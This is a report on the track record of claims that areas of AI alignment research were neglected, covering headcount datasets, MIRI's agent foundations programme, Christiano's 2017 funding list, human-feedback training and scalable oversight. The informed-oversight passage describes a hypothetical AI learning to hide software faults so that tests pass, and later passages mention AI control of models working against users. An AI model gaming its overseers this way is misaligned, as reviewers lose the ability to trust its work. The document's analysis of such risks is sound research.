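# Were they really neglected? The track record of judgments about overlooked areas of AI alignment research

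## What it means to call a research area neglected, and how to check the call later

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, even once the systems are too capable for people to check their work directly. It is part of technical AI safety, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring them for misbehaviour and hardening them against attack. Work on laws, treaties and company policy belongs to a separate field, AI governance. The technical problem remains unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an overview from March 2026, describes models as becoming better aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

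AI alignment is a small field, and its members often argue about where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go. One of their most common arguments is that some area is neglected. In this report, a neglect call is a dated public statement, by a named person or body, that a research area has too few people or too little money for its importance. Students choose doctoral topics and funders design grant rounds based on these statements. Each neglect call also contains a claim about numbers, so people can check it years later.

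### Where the idea comes from

The habit of asking what is neglected came from philanthropy. GiveWell (2013), an American charity evaluator, explained how its GiveWell Labs project would choose causes to fund. Staff would ask what each problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. They would look for causes where philanthropic money and presence were unusually low relative to the importance of the problem and the chances of progress. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Researchers thank it in far more AI safety papers than any other philanthropic funder, so the framework and much of the field's money have the same origin.

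A year later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Holden Karnofsky named importance, tractability (the prospects of success) and crowdedness as criteria. He noted that an area can be crowded in some respects but not others, with plenty of academic research but hardly any think-tank work, for example. He also expected that one would have to know an area better to tell whether ideas that looked neglected from outside really were.

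Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the three criteria into quantities in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers.) His definitions are:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
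- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ one extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the marginal value of a person or a dollar, which is the good that one more does given what people already spend. On this definition, neglectedness is inversely proportional to headcount, since adding one person to an area with N people is an increase of 100/N percent.

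The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours popularised this version. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a neglect score of 8 to a problem with 100 full-time staff and 6 to one with 1,000, so that every two points represent a factor of ten. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that the neglect scale spans six orders of magnitude and the tractability scale only four, and that the true spread of tractability is probably two or three. An error in the headcount can therefore distort the final ranking more than an error in estimating tractability.

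### Why the size of an area should matter

The definitions alone don't explain why the next person would do less good in a crowded area. The usual explanation is diminishing returns, and Cotton-Barratt gave an argument for a particular form of it. Suppose a research field consists of separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, so that there are about as many ten-year problems as one-year problems, and that the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. Researchers solve them roughly from easiest to hardest. Solving the ten-year problems takes ten times as much work as solving the one-year problems and brings the same benefit. Each doubling of total effort therefore produces about the same amount of good, so the value of the field grows with the logarithm of the effort.

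In symbols, if N people work in an area and produce value V, then V = k log N, where log is the natural logarithm and k reflects the area's importance and tractability. One more person adds k log((N + 1)/N), which is nearly k/N. The tenth person in an area adds about ten times as much as the hundredth, and going from 10 people to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200.

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) offered drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research progress as evidence for the pattern. He also found models that depart from it. In one, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Researchers cannot tell which problems are easy, so they work on all of them in parallel. When total effort doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the logarithmic rule predicts that the value of further effort will halve, but in this model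 it falls by a factor of only about 1.4.

In Cotton-Barratt's argument, effort means all the work people have put into a field so far, but a typical neglect call cites the number of people working there now. Suppose ten people have worked in one area for ten years and fifty have worked in another for two. Both groups have put in 100 person-years, so by the theory, other things equal, one more person-year is worth about the same in either area. By headcount, though, the older area looks five times as neglected. This difference matters for small, long-lived areas such as agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and decisions are.

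The 1/N rule also fails when work needs a minimum team. If a task takes two people, the first achieves nothing alone, so the second adds all the value. Similarly, an experiment may need engineers and a large computing budget before it produces any result, so a lone newcomer to an empty area may achieve less than they would as the tenth member of an existing group. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales but is unsure, because the first people into an area also discover whether it is worth entering. The formula is also undefined at N = 0, where it divides by zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that any problem attracts at least $1 million a year until a thorough search shows otherwise.

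A single idea can be worth more than everything else in a field combined, but Cotton-Barratt assumes this doesn't happen. He also trusts the logarithmic rule least near the beginning and end of a field, which is a problem because many neglect calls concern areas that have barely begun.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, takes the objection further. It argues that for some problems nearly all the value comes when the solution is complete, so each hour of work toward it counts equally, however many people came before. One of its examples is AI alignment, on the view that an almost-correct solution could still be fatal. Researchers disagree about whether alignment is like that. 1/N matters much more if each partial safeguard removes some of the risk than if only a complete solution counts. The essay adds that a few unusual people tend to produce most of the progress on any problem,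 so a person's fit with an area may outweigh the number of people working on it.

Why an area is empty also matters. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only where other people have stayed away for bad reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* uses a simple mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that neglect is a weak guide to marginal value, even if returns diminish, when the other actors share your values, are well informed and behave fairly rationally. Such actors may well have looked at the area and decided against it. This caveat matters more in alignment research than in work on, say, farm animals or tropical disease, because alignment researchers read one another's posts, share many of the same fears and have often considered the area that a colleague calls neglected, whereas a government that spends nothing on a problem may never have thought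 about it.

### Absolute, relative and lasting neglect

People use the word in at least three senses and often leave open which one they mean.

*Absolute neglect* means that few people work on an area, whether or not it is important. An example is the work of the research group Simplex, which studies what structures a system must track to predict the future and looks for them inside neural networks. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists two researchers there and estimates the effort at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where part-time work counts as a fraction of one.

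*Relative neglect* means that fewer people work on an area than its importance warrants, even if the number is large. GiveWell's original criterion was a relative one. According to the same review of 2024, more than 100 full-time equivalents work on testing what models can do and are inclined to do, and nobody can regulate AI without such tests. A reader who agrees that the tests are essential to regulation could reasonably think that a hundred or so people are far too few.

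*Lasting neglect* means that the area will still be small when a newcomer is ready to contribute, or when the results are needed. A student who began a doctorate in early 2022 might have chosen model testing because hardly anyone did it. The next year the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which by 2025 had about 50 people in technical safety. The student would have been right that few people worked on testing in 2022, but badly wrong to expect the same at graduation. The student may still have been right about relative neglect throughout, if the need for tests grew as quickly as the number of testers.

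A judgment that an area is neglected can be right that few people work on it but wrong that it needs more, or the reverse. For example, an area of 1,000 people is not small, but someone who calls it neglected could still be right that it needs 5,000.

Absolute neglect is the easiest to check, because it takes only a headcount from the time. Lasting neglect requires a second headcount later. This sense matters most to a student, but 80,000 Hours concedes that it has no general method for predicting future effort, beyond considering where resources are heading. Relative neglect can't be checked by counting alone, because two people can agree on every number and still disagree about importance. It is best checked indirectly, by looking at whether later researchers, companies or governments came to depend on the area's results, or found that they lacked results they needed.

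Almost any problem can look neglected if an evaluator uses a broad version of it to estimate importance and a narrow version to count the people working on it. *ITN 201*, a guide to rough calculations with the framework, warns against this error. In alignment, it would mean crediting a technique with a share in preventing catastrophe but counting only the four people who use its name, even though researchers in neighbouring areas may be solving the same problem under another label.

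### How to check an old call

A fair check starts with who called the area neglected, when, and in which sense. It then needs the number of people in the area at that time and at a later date. Because nearly everything in AI safety has grown, it also needs to compare the area's growth with that of technical AI safety as a whole. If an area went from 10 people to 20 while the field also doubled, its share of the field did not change. An area has *filled* only if its share has clearly risen since the call.

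If an area later attracts many researchers, that counts only against a prediction that it would stay neglected. When a respected researcher says an area needs people and people then join it, the call itself may have drawn them in. An area can also stay small either because researchers ignored good advice or because they rightly ignored bad advice.

The well-known cases are a poor sample for checking whether these calls were right. People remember a call when the area later became famous, as happened with mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. They forget calls about areas that produced a few papers and then died out. Suppose that four out of twenty calls concerned areas that later attracted many researchers, and that people remember those four and one other. Judging from memory, they would conclude that 80% of the areas called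 neglected later drew many researchers, when the true figure is 20%.

A complete published list gives a fairer test. When one person scores every area on a list at a single date, the failures remain visible alongside the successes. Andrew Critch did this for ten areas in 2020, and Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside did something similar in 2022. Choosing which areas to include still biases a list, but the published version can't be revised with hindsight.

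### McAleese's count of the field

One of the two sources behind most quoted headcounts is a dataset by Stephen McAleese, who estimated in 2022 that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and another 100 on governance and other non-technical work. McAleese's September 2025 update found about 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations (604 in a second version of the same post) and roughly 500 non-technical FTEs. An exponential curve fitted to the technical totals grows by 21% a year, doubling in about 3.6 years.

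For the 2025 edition, McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites, staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He then, in effect, made an informed guess for each organisation. Some of the resulting faults matter to anyone checking a claim that an area is neglected.

The count covers people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. An academic in technical safety objected that this leaves out many university researchers who do the same work without the label. The count also includes some staff who do other work, though the academic expected the omitted researchers to outnumber them.

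Each organisation is counted under a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs fall under interpretability and all 15 of OpenAI's under the safety of language models, although both companies work on many areas. Scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided, has no category and is counted under "miscellaneous". The totals for single areas are therefore much less reliable than the total for the field. Apart Research is also listed twice by mistake, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese confirmed the error when a reader found it. It inflates the total by at most about 6%.

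The growth rate of 21% a year is probably too low, because McAleese's 2025 model gives every organisation its present size in every year since its founding, which inflates the earlier totals. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having its present 30 FTEs in 2010. The model's total for 2015 was about 50, but a reader who had been in the field then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the figure was too high. The 2022 edition, which modelled each organisation as growing steadily from zero, gave 28%. The two headline totals, 300 and 620, imply about 27%, though they were calculated with different methods.

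Other people's estimates of the technical field are much lower, at about 30 people in 2017, 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. One count for 2022 was 100, a third of McAleese's. But a December 2022 attempt to measure the same quantity by three methods produced means of 196, 267 and 580. Growth from 30 people in 2017 to 100 in 2022 is again about 27% a year. Estimators disagree by a factor of three or more about the field's size, but rather less about how quickly it is growing.

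Even so, the difference between 21% and 28% annual growth is large enough to change the verdict on an area. Over seven years, the field grows 3.8-fold at the lower rate and 5.6-fold at the higher one. An area that grew fivefold in that time would have gained share of the field at the lower rate but lost share at the higher one.

### The shallow reviews, and what there is for 2026

The second source is a series of surveys that list active research agendas. A small team has published one each year since 2023 under the title "shallow review". An entry typically gives an agenda's aim, some of the people, some recent papers and the main criticisms. The 2023 edition included any agenda that the compilers had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. The compilers expected that edition to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. In 2024 they spent about an hour on each entry,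 used only public information and gave many FTE estimates as wide ranges, such as 1–10 or 10–50. An area in the second range could grow nearly fivefold without its listed estimate changing.

The 2025 edition relies more on counts of papers and posts. According to its *Methodology* page, software gathered more than 3,000 links, and a language model filtered and sorted them. The automatic passes missed things systematically, so the team went through the filtered links again by hand and then asked 50 researchers to look over the parts they knew. A reader still found that the three outputs in the entry on "neglected approaches" had working links under invented titles, and that the critique listed beside them had a placeholder instead of a web address and seemed not to exist. The compilers have since updated the post. Invented titles have little effect on a count if the links are real, but they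 do show that the entry was only lightly checked.

A worse weakness for measuring growth is that the reviews' search effort and categories change from one edition to the next. The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. The same *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which over two years would turn 200 links into fewer than 300. Most of the rise must come from a more thorough search, which the compilers acknowledge. They also split, merged and renamed agendas, so entries with similar titles in different editions need not cover the same work.

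Headcount estimates also change from year to year. For routine work on tuning models to give better answers, which the reviews classify as "iterative alignment", the estimate was roughly 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025, though nothing suggests that half of those people left. Each of these figures is as large as McAleese's estimate for the whole field, or nearly as large. Whether an area makes up a tenth of technical AI safety or a thirtieth can therefore depend on whether the total includes commercial model tuning.

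McAleese's latest count is from September 2025, and the latest shallow review covers the year to the end of November 2025. For 2026, the closest substitute is a count of conference papers. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. AI safety's share of the papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, with one of the three conferences still to come).

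By this measure, the field grew fifteenfold, from 48 safety papers in 2022 to 744 in 2025, while McAleese's total doubled. Both can be true because most of the new authors come from outside the organisations McAleese counted. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a visible tie to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose text was available. The count covers only conference papers, so it misses the workshop papers, reports and forum posts in which much safety research appears. AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its users, accounts for 9 papers in the whole set, although Redwood Research alone has about ten people working on it.

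Dividing an area's headcount from one of these sources by a field total from another can show almost any trend. It is safer to take the area's share of the field from the same source at both dates, and to disregard any change smaller than a factor of two. This is seldom possible for calls made before 2022, because the reviews had not begun and McAleese's figures for those years are backward projections. The early headcounts therefore have to come from staff lists and the memories of people who were there.

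## The first calls, 2014 to 2018: the theory of agents and human oversight of AI

In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, asked researchers to work on a set of mathematical problems that it did not expect ordinary AI research to address. In August 2017 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with about $120,000 to give away, listed twenty directions that he thought were probably neglected, including how people can supervise an AI that has information they lack. MIRI's area is about as small today as it was in 2014. Around a thousand people now do work related to Christiano's problem, tuning commercial models with human feedback, but far fewer work on the problem he described.

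### What MIRI wanted people to study

According to a MIRI strategy update (MIRI, 2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on the theory of agents.

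In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research programme, which the institute announced on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). They chose six topics. Four concerned reliable reasoning: how an agent should model a world it is part of, what makes a decision good, how to reason about logical facts not yet worked out, and how to trust a successor smarter than oneself. The other two were how to design systems that tolerate human error and how a system could learn what people value.

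Soares and Fallenstein wanted the theory to be developed before the machines were built, and used the history of chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that AI in 2014 still lacked a theory like Shannon's.

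One of their problems, *naturalized induction*, is an example of the research they meant. It starts from an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The predictor receives a string of bits, one at a time, and guesses the next. It considers every computer program that could be producing the string and gives a program L bits long a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. It discards any program that gets a bit wrong. Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long that outputs 0 next and one 13 bits long that outputs 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9.

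This settles what counts as a good guess only for a predictor outside the world it is predicting. A real AI runs on hardware that is part of that world. Technicians can change its memory, and its forecasts may alter the events they are about. Solomonoff's predictor cannot represent any of this. It also needs unlimited computing power, so none of the programs on its list describes a world that could contain it.

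The repair is to keep only the programs that describe a world containing the agent. This was hard because a program that simulates physics has no label on the part that is the agent, and there was no agreed way to tell whether a given algorithm is running within it. Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked for a formal statement of the whole problem, including which worlds count, how to weight them by simplicity and how to score the agent.

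Another problem on the list was how an AI that rewrites itself or builds a smarter AI can trust the result. It cannot predict everything its successor will do, since a system it could fully predict would be no smarter than itself. A natural argument for trust is that the successor reasons the same way and that this reasoning is sound. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot certify a successor that uses the same rules. MIRI's researchers had partial solutions in simplified settings, but the general problem was open.

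### Why MIRI expected nobody else to do it

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they had limited themselves to "uncrowded" domains. They considered program verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, crucial. They left it out mainly because a lively community was already studying it. A revised version of the report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave the area its name. In it they listed four criteria for topics, which had to be uncrowded, allow immediate progress, help with aligned systems in particular, and be unsafe to leave to AI systems.

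They thought not only that few people were working on these problems in 2014, but also that "normal" AI research might never solve them, which makes this a call about lasting neglect. They based their argument on what developers need. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. If an AI plays against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then earns $1 more whatever the copy does, so this reasoning recommends defection. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1, when both would have got $2 by cooperating.

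A developer could sell a system with this flaw for years without noticing. Soares and Fallenstein thought that such reasoning, along with rules of thumb that work though nobody quite understands why, might be enough to build machines smarter than people. If so, companies would have no commercial reason to fund the better theory, and a system could become very powerful before anyone knew how to align it.

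On this point they have been right so far. Companies have built very capable models without a theory of embedded agents or of logical counterfactuals, using training methods whose results nobody can fully explain. This doesn't establish the separate claim that the missing theory was necessary for alignment, which researchers still disagree about.

The report also answered the objection that the work might prove irrelevant. It acknowledged that anyone who works in advance runs that risk, but said the alternative was to try to produce all the relevant theory at the last minute. It described the results as likely to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred. MIRI's leaders later gave up on the programme over this question of time.

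### From ten people to eight

McAleese's 2025 dataset lists MIRI as having ten full-time equivalents in agent foundations from its founding until 2024. This single guess for the whole period is probably too high for some years, because MIRI focused mainly on different research with much more engineering between 2017 and 2020. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed". His comment did not refer to agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

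MIRI (2024) writes in its end-of-year report that it began withdrawing from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. By 2023 its priorities had become policy and public communication. In mid-2024 MIRI announced in its newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

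In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, by then an independent researcher, wrote that he had not secured funding a little over a month after losing his job and had opened a page where readers could support him by monthly subscription. He planned to continue working on agent foundations anyway. His main research programme is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. This is the successor problem from the 2014 agenda, which was still open ten years later.

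McAleese's dataset for 2025 still includes three agent foundations groups: Dovetail Research with five FTEs, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together they make up 1.3% of his total of 620 technical FTEs. The technical organisations in the same table that already existed in 2015 have 56 FTEs at their listed sizes. MIRI accounts for ten of these, or 18%. The true share in 2015 may have been higher, because the dataset overstates early totals.

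McAleese's count of eight people leaves out freelancers such as Demski because it covers only organisations. But agent foundations would have needed about 110 people in 2025 to keep an 18% share of the field, and nobody suggests that the count missed a hundred freelancers. The area has lost most of its share, even if its headcount has hardly changed.

The annual reviews of research agendas cover a wider group, including academics and people at large companies. The 2023 shallow review, compiled by Gavin Leech and colleagues, and its successor, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, both list several small agendas on the nature of agents and their goals.

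| Agenda | FTEs, 2023 | FTEs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal models of agents and their incentives | 4–8 | 1–10 |
| Hierarchical agency (agents made up of agents) | 4 | 1–10 |
| Shard theory (motives as a bundle of separate influences) | 4 | 1–10 |
| Boundaries between agents and their environment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (CORAL) | 2 | 3 |
| Fully formal goals for an AI (Orthogonal) | 3? | 1–10 |
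| Natural abstractions (whether different minds form the same concepts) | 2? | 1–10 |

These seven entries add up to 20 to 24 FTEs in 2023 and 8.5 to 53.5 in 2024, a range too wide to show whether the area grew or shrank. Some of the entries have moved away from MIRI's programme. The causal work is partly a DeepMind project, and the 2024 compilers described the successors of shard theory as mostly experimental machine learning. Even counting these, a few dozen people at most worked on the theory of agents.

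Funding followed the same pattern. The 2024 review lists publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 of $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda, $60,000 for Dovetail and $55,000 for Orthogonal's approach. Redwood Research, the AI control group, had $6.4 million, about 27 times as much as the three combined.

More money for theory has since become available. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund of over £15 million, says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates, and its research agenda runs from theory to experiments. OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million and said it wanted to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the big laboratories. Open Philanthropy (2025) included the heading "Trust from first principles" in its call for safety research, although the first motivation it gave was safety techniques for language-model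 agents near human level. A theorist of agents might win a grant from such a fund, but general money for alignment theory may just as easily go to people who study neural networks. None of these announcements established a new agent foundations group.

### Overlooked or rejected?

Agent foundations was not an obscure area. Three years after MIRI's report, the Future of Life Institute published *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017), a list of AI safety subjects it wanted to fund. Many of the examples came from two agendas, one of which was Agent Foundations. MIRI was among the oldest organisations in the field, and most people who chose other work in alignment had at least heard of its programme.

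The best-documented rejection of the programme came from Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the Agent Foundations team. According to the MIRI newsletter, the rapid progress of AI made them increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. They did not say that the problems were the wrong ones. In a poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence was nine years. A theory that takes thirty years to complete is not much use on that schedule, so the 2014 claim that the work would be useful on any timeline looks too optimistic.

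Their doubts also went far beyond agent foundations. In the MIRI strategy update, both men say that humanity should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. The update describes the rest of the field as working mostly on topics other than the core difficulties. Because the founders thought the other areas were hopeless too, their departure isn't evidence that the people who went into those areas chose better.

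Readers of the newsletter saw a tension in the decision, because MIRI was now calling for a halt to frontier AI development, and the point of a halt is to gain time for something. One commenter asked why MIRI would not at least host research on problems it believed somebody must eventually solve. A MIRI employee answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though the employee was glad the work existed. Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that human theorists should be ready to use AI research assistants when these become good enough. After talking to the team, this reader concluded that the team would do better in an organisation that believed in its work.

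Another reason to stay away is that the theory may not fit neural networks. The 2014 agenda describes a designer who can specify an agent's goals, the worlds it considers possible and its rules of inference. People who train neural networks specify none of these directly. They choose an architecture, data and a training signal, and then have to investigate what the training produced. They can't learn what to change from a theorem about ideal decisions. Funders have also tied money to work with deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered such projects up to $1 million per proposal.

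Defenders can reply that Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, and never promised a recipe. If training produces a network that pursues goals across many situations and can alter its own code, then the successor problem applies to it, however its developers made it. Developers could then use the theory to work out which failures to look for, as a programmer can use Shannon's tree to see what a chess shortcut leaves out. This reply has some force, but it would be stronger if agent theorists had predicted a particular failure that developers then found in a trained model and fixed with the theory's help.

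In a discussion of the institute's 2025 fundraiser, an employee of MIRI (2025) called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. An employee has reason to judge the team favorably. Shaping how people discuss agency is also a smaller achievement than giving developers a method they rely on, but it has some value in a field where people struggled even to state the problem.

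Barriers to entry also kept the numbers down. MIRI often sent researchers and engineers to Redwood Research when they did not obviously fit its own "far more unusual and constrained research niches". Demski thought secrecy was another problem, because keeping some of MIRI's work private removed the feedback that public research gets and slowed the work considerably. Both problems would make it harder for an interested student to join, but they have no bearing on whether the questions were worth asking.

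MIRI was therefore right that few people worked on the area in 2014 and that it would stay uncrowded. Its call for more people is harder to judge. The evidence suggests that people knew about the area and mostly turned it down because they thought the work would take too long, had too little connection to neural networks, or offered no clear way to start. That weakens the usual argument that one more researcher is especially valuable in a small field. But the objection about time depends on forecasts of AI progress, and a long pause in AI development would remove most of it.

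Ambitious mathematical theory could still get funding. The 2024 review lists 10 to 50 FTEs and more than $10 million for attempts to build AI systems that must supply proofs that their actions are safe. It also lists $1.7 million for the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, to formalise explanations of what neural networks do. Funders seem to have paid for theory when they could see how it might apply to an existing system or one that engineers could plausibly build.

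### The topic on MIRI's list that industry wanted

The last of MIRI's six uncrowded topics was value learning. Nobody can write down everything people want, so this research looks for ways a system could learn it from examples. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a system trained on many observations of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad". It might conclude that people value human-shaped objects that imitate happiness, and fill the world with simple smiling robots. Soares and Fallenstein wanted methods that would detect such an ambiguity in the training data and ask the operators about it.

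Other researchers soon took an interest. In a second MIRI agenda, on machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) described eight areas, some about specifying values, and noted that many already interested the wider machine-learning community. The next year, the Future of Life Institute included "scalable reward learning" in its list. Human feedback is limited and slow to obtain, so the institute wanted ways to learn people's preferences from less of it.

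Normal AI research therefore took up part of one topic that MIRI had thought it might neglect. Any company that wants its model to follow instructions has to teach it what users prefer, but doesn't need a theory of naturalized induction.

### Christiano's list of August 2017

The best record of what an alignment researcher considered neglected at this time is a short funding notice, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017). Christiano offered $10,000 a month for one to twelve months of full-time work, intended for topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or for people with unusual backgrounds. He listed twenty directions that seemed interesting to him and "particularly likely to be neglected". The same list also circulates separately, undated, as *AI alignment topics*.

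The notice carries Christiano's name and the date August 2017, but its last section puts the first round of grants in "October 2017", two months later. The year is almost certainly a slip for 2016, since the main text mentions a first round "last October" and another in April. The sums also fit 2016, with $40,000 in the first round and $70,000 allocated by August. Christiano later added a line saying he no longer makes grants.

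His wording was more cautious than MIRI's. He gave no headcounts, called the directions only *likely* to be neglected, and warned that the list leaned towards topics he considered important. At his rates, the $120,000 budget would pay one researcher for one year to cover twenty directions.

The first problem on the list is informed oversight. Christiano asked how to train an AI both to act and to provide information that helps an overseer evaluate the action. Suppose an AI writes repairs for a bank's software, and a human reviewer has an hour to rate each one out of ten. One repair removes a fault, while another only hides it so that the usual tests pass. The reviewer can't tell them apart and gives both an eight. If the reviewer's rating is the only training signal, training doesn't favour the repair that removes the fault, and if hiding faults is easier, the AI will tend to learn to hide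 them more often.

A more diligent reviewer helps only up to a point, because some faults would take weeks to find. But the AI may have computed the information the reviewer needs, such as which line still fails and on what input. An informed overseer would receive that information together with the repair. However, the information comes from the system under review, and training may reward that system for leaving out the damaging part. Rewarding the AI for useful disclosures does not solve this, because somebody must then judge whether the disclosures are complete.

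Two other directions on the list are related to informed oversight but separate from it. "Amplification" concerns whether several fairly capable AIs can work together as a better one, which might then help a person judge difficult work. "Semi-supervised RL" concerns how few human ratings a system needs. It addresses the cost of human judgment rather than its limits, which are the subject of informed oversight. A company can cut the cost of ratings without making the raters any better at spotting hidden faults.

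Informed oversight is only one of the list's twenty items, and the later fame of related topics is not enough to credit Christiano with foresight. Judging the list fairly would require following all twenty. "Scalable transparency", the study of what happens inside large models, also drew many people later, but other items are much narrower, such as whether alignment would be harder for systems that evolve through culture instead of individual selection.

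### Human feedback became an industry

Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback filled the area around informed oversight. In this method, people see two of a model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. A lead of one point means people prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The scores therefore measure what raters choose. If two-thirds of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will score the wrong answer about 0.7 points higher, and further training will push the original model towards confident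 mistakes. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

The method is still very useful, because people can judge the answers to most of what users ask a chatbot. The 2023 review listed about 1,000 FTEs for this and related techniques, and described the resources as some large fraction of the AI industry. It called human feedback one of the "industrialised forms" of reward learning, the older academic area, for which the 2024 review lists only 10 or more FTEs.

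The whole alignment field had about 30 people in 2017. Even if all of them had worked on human feedback, the number doing so would have grown more than thirtyfold by 2023, while McAleese's estimate of the whole field for 2022 is only about ten times the 2017 figure. Output tuning is therefore no longer neglected. The comparison is loose, because most of the thousand people counted in output tuning are product staff, whom McAleese leaves out. The 2023 review also questioned whether the work was really a research agenda. Its compilers had to guess why anyone would expect it to make very capable systems safe, because they knew of no company that had set out the argument.

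Anyone who took the 2017 notice as advice to work on human ratings would have found many other people working on them within a few years. That would not count against Christiano, because he had asked for something else. Andrew Critch's 2020 scores allow a more direct test because they treat preference learning as a separate area.

### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Informed oversight is part of scalable oversight, which has also grown, though much less. The 2023 review includes a joint effort by Anthropic and New York University, based on the premise that current methods such as human feedback will falter as models take on harder questions. The compilers also remarked that the big laboratories seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight".

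OpenAI made the most visible bet in 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to solve the alignment problem within four years. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it was aligned, and use it for much of the remaining work. The plan depended on oversight, because people would have to tell good research from research that only looked good. The 2023 review estimated that the team had about 30 full-time-equivalent staff and that the 20% of OpenAI's computing power promised to it was worth roughly $100 million.

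The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, so the $100 million in the field map was a promise that overstated the real effort. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including cofounder John Schulman. A student who relied on a count from late 2023 would have thought the area was well staffed, then seen its largest team disappear within months.

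The 2024 review lists 10 to 50 FTEs under oversight for automated alignment research, which was the aim of the Superalignment team. It gives the same range for experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's imperfect judgments and check whether it outperforms the weak model. This stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Leike is listed under both categories, so the two figures can't simply be added. The review puts a question mark for the oversight teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

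Scalable oversight has clearly grown in absolute terms, but these numbers do not show whether it grew faster than the field. The 30 people on the Superalignment team were about a tenth of McAleese's total for 2022. In 2017, three people would have made up the same share of a field of 30. Counting oversight teams elsewhere would raise the later share, but nobody has published a reliable count for either year.

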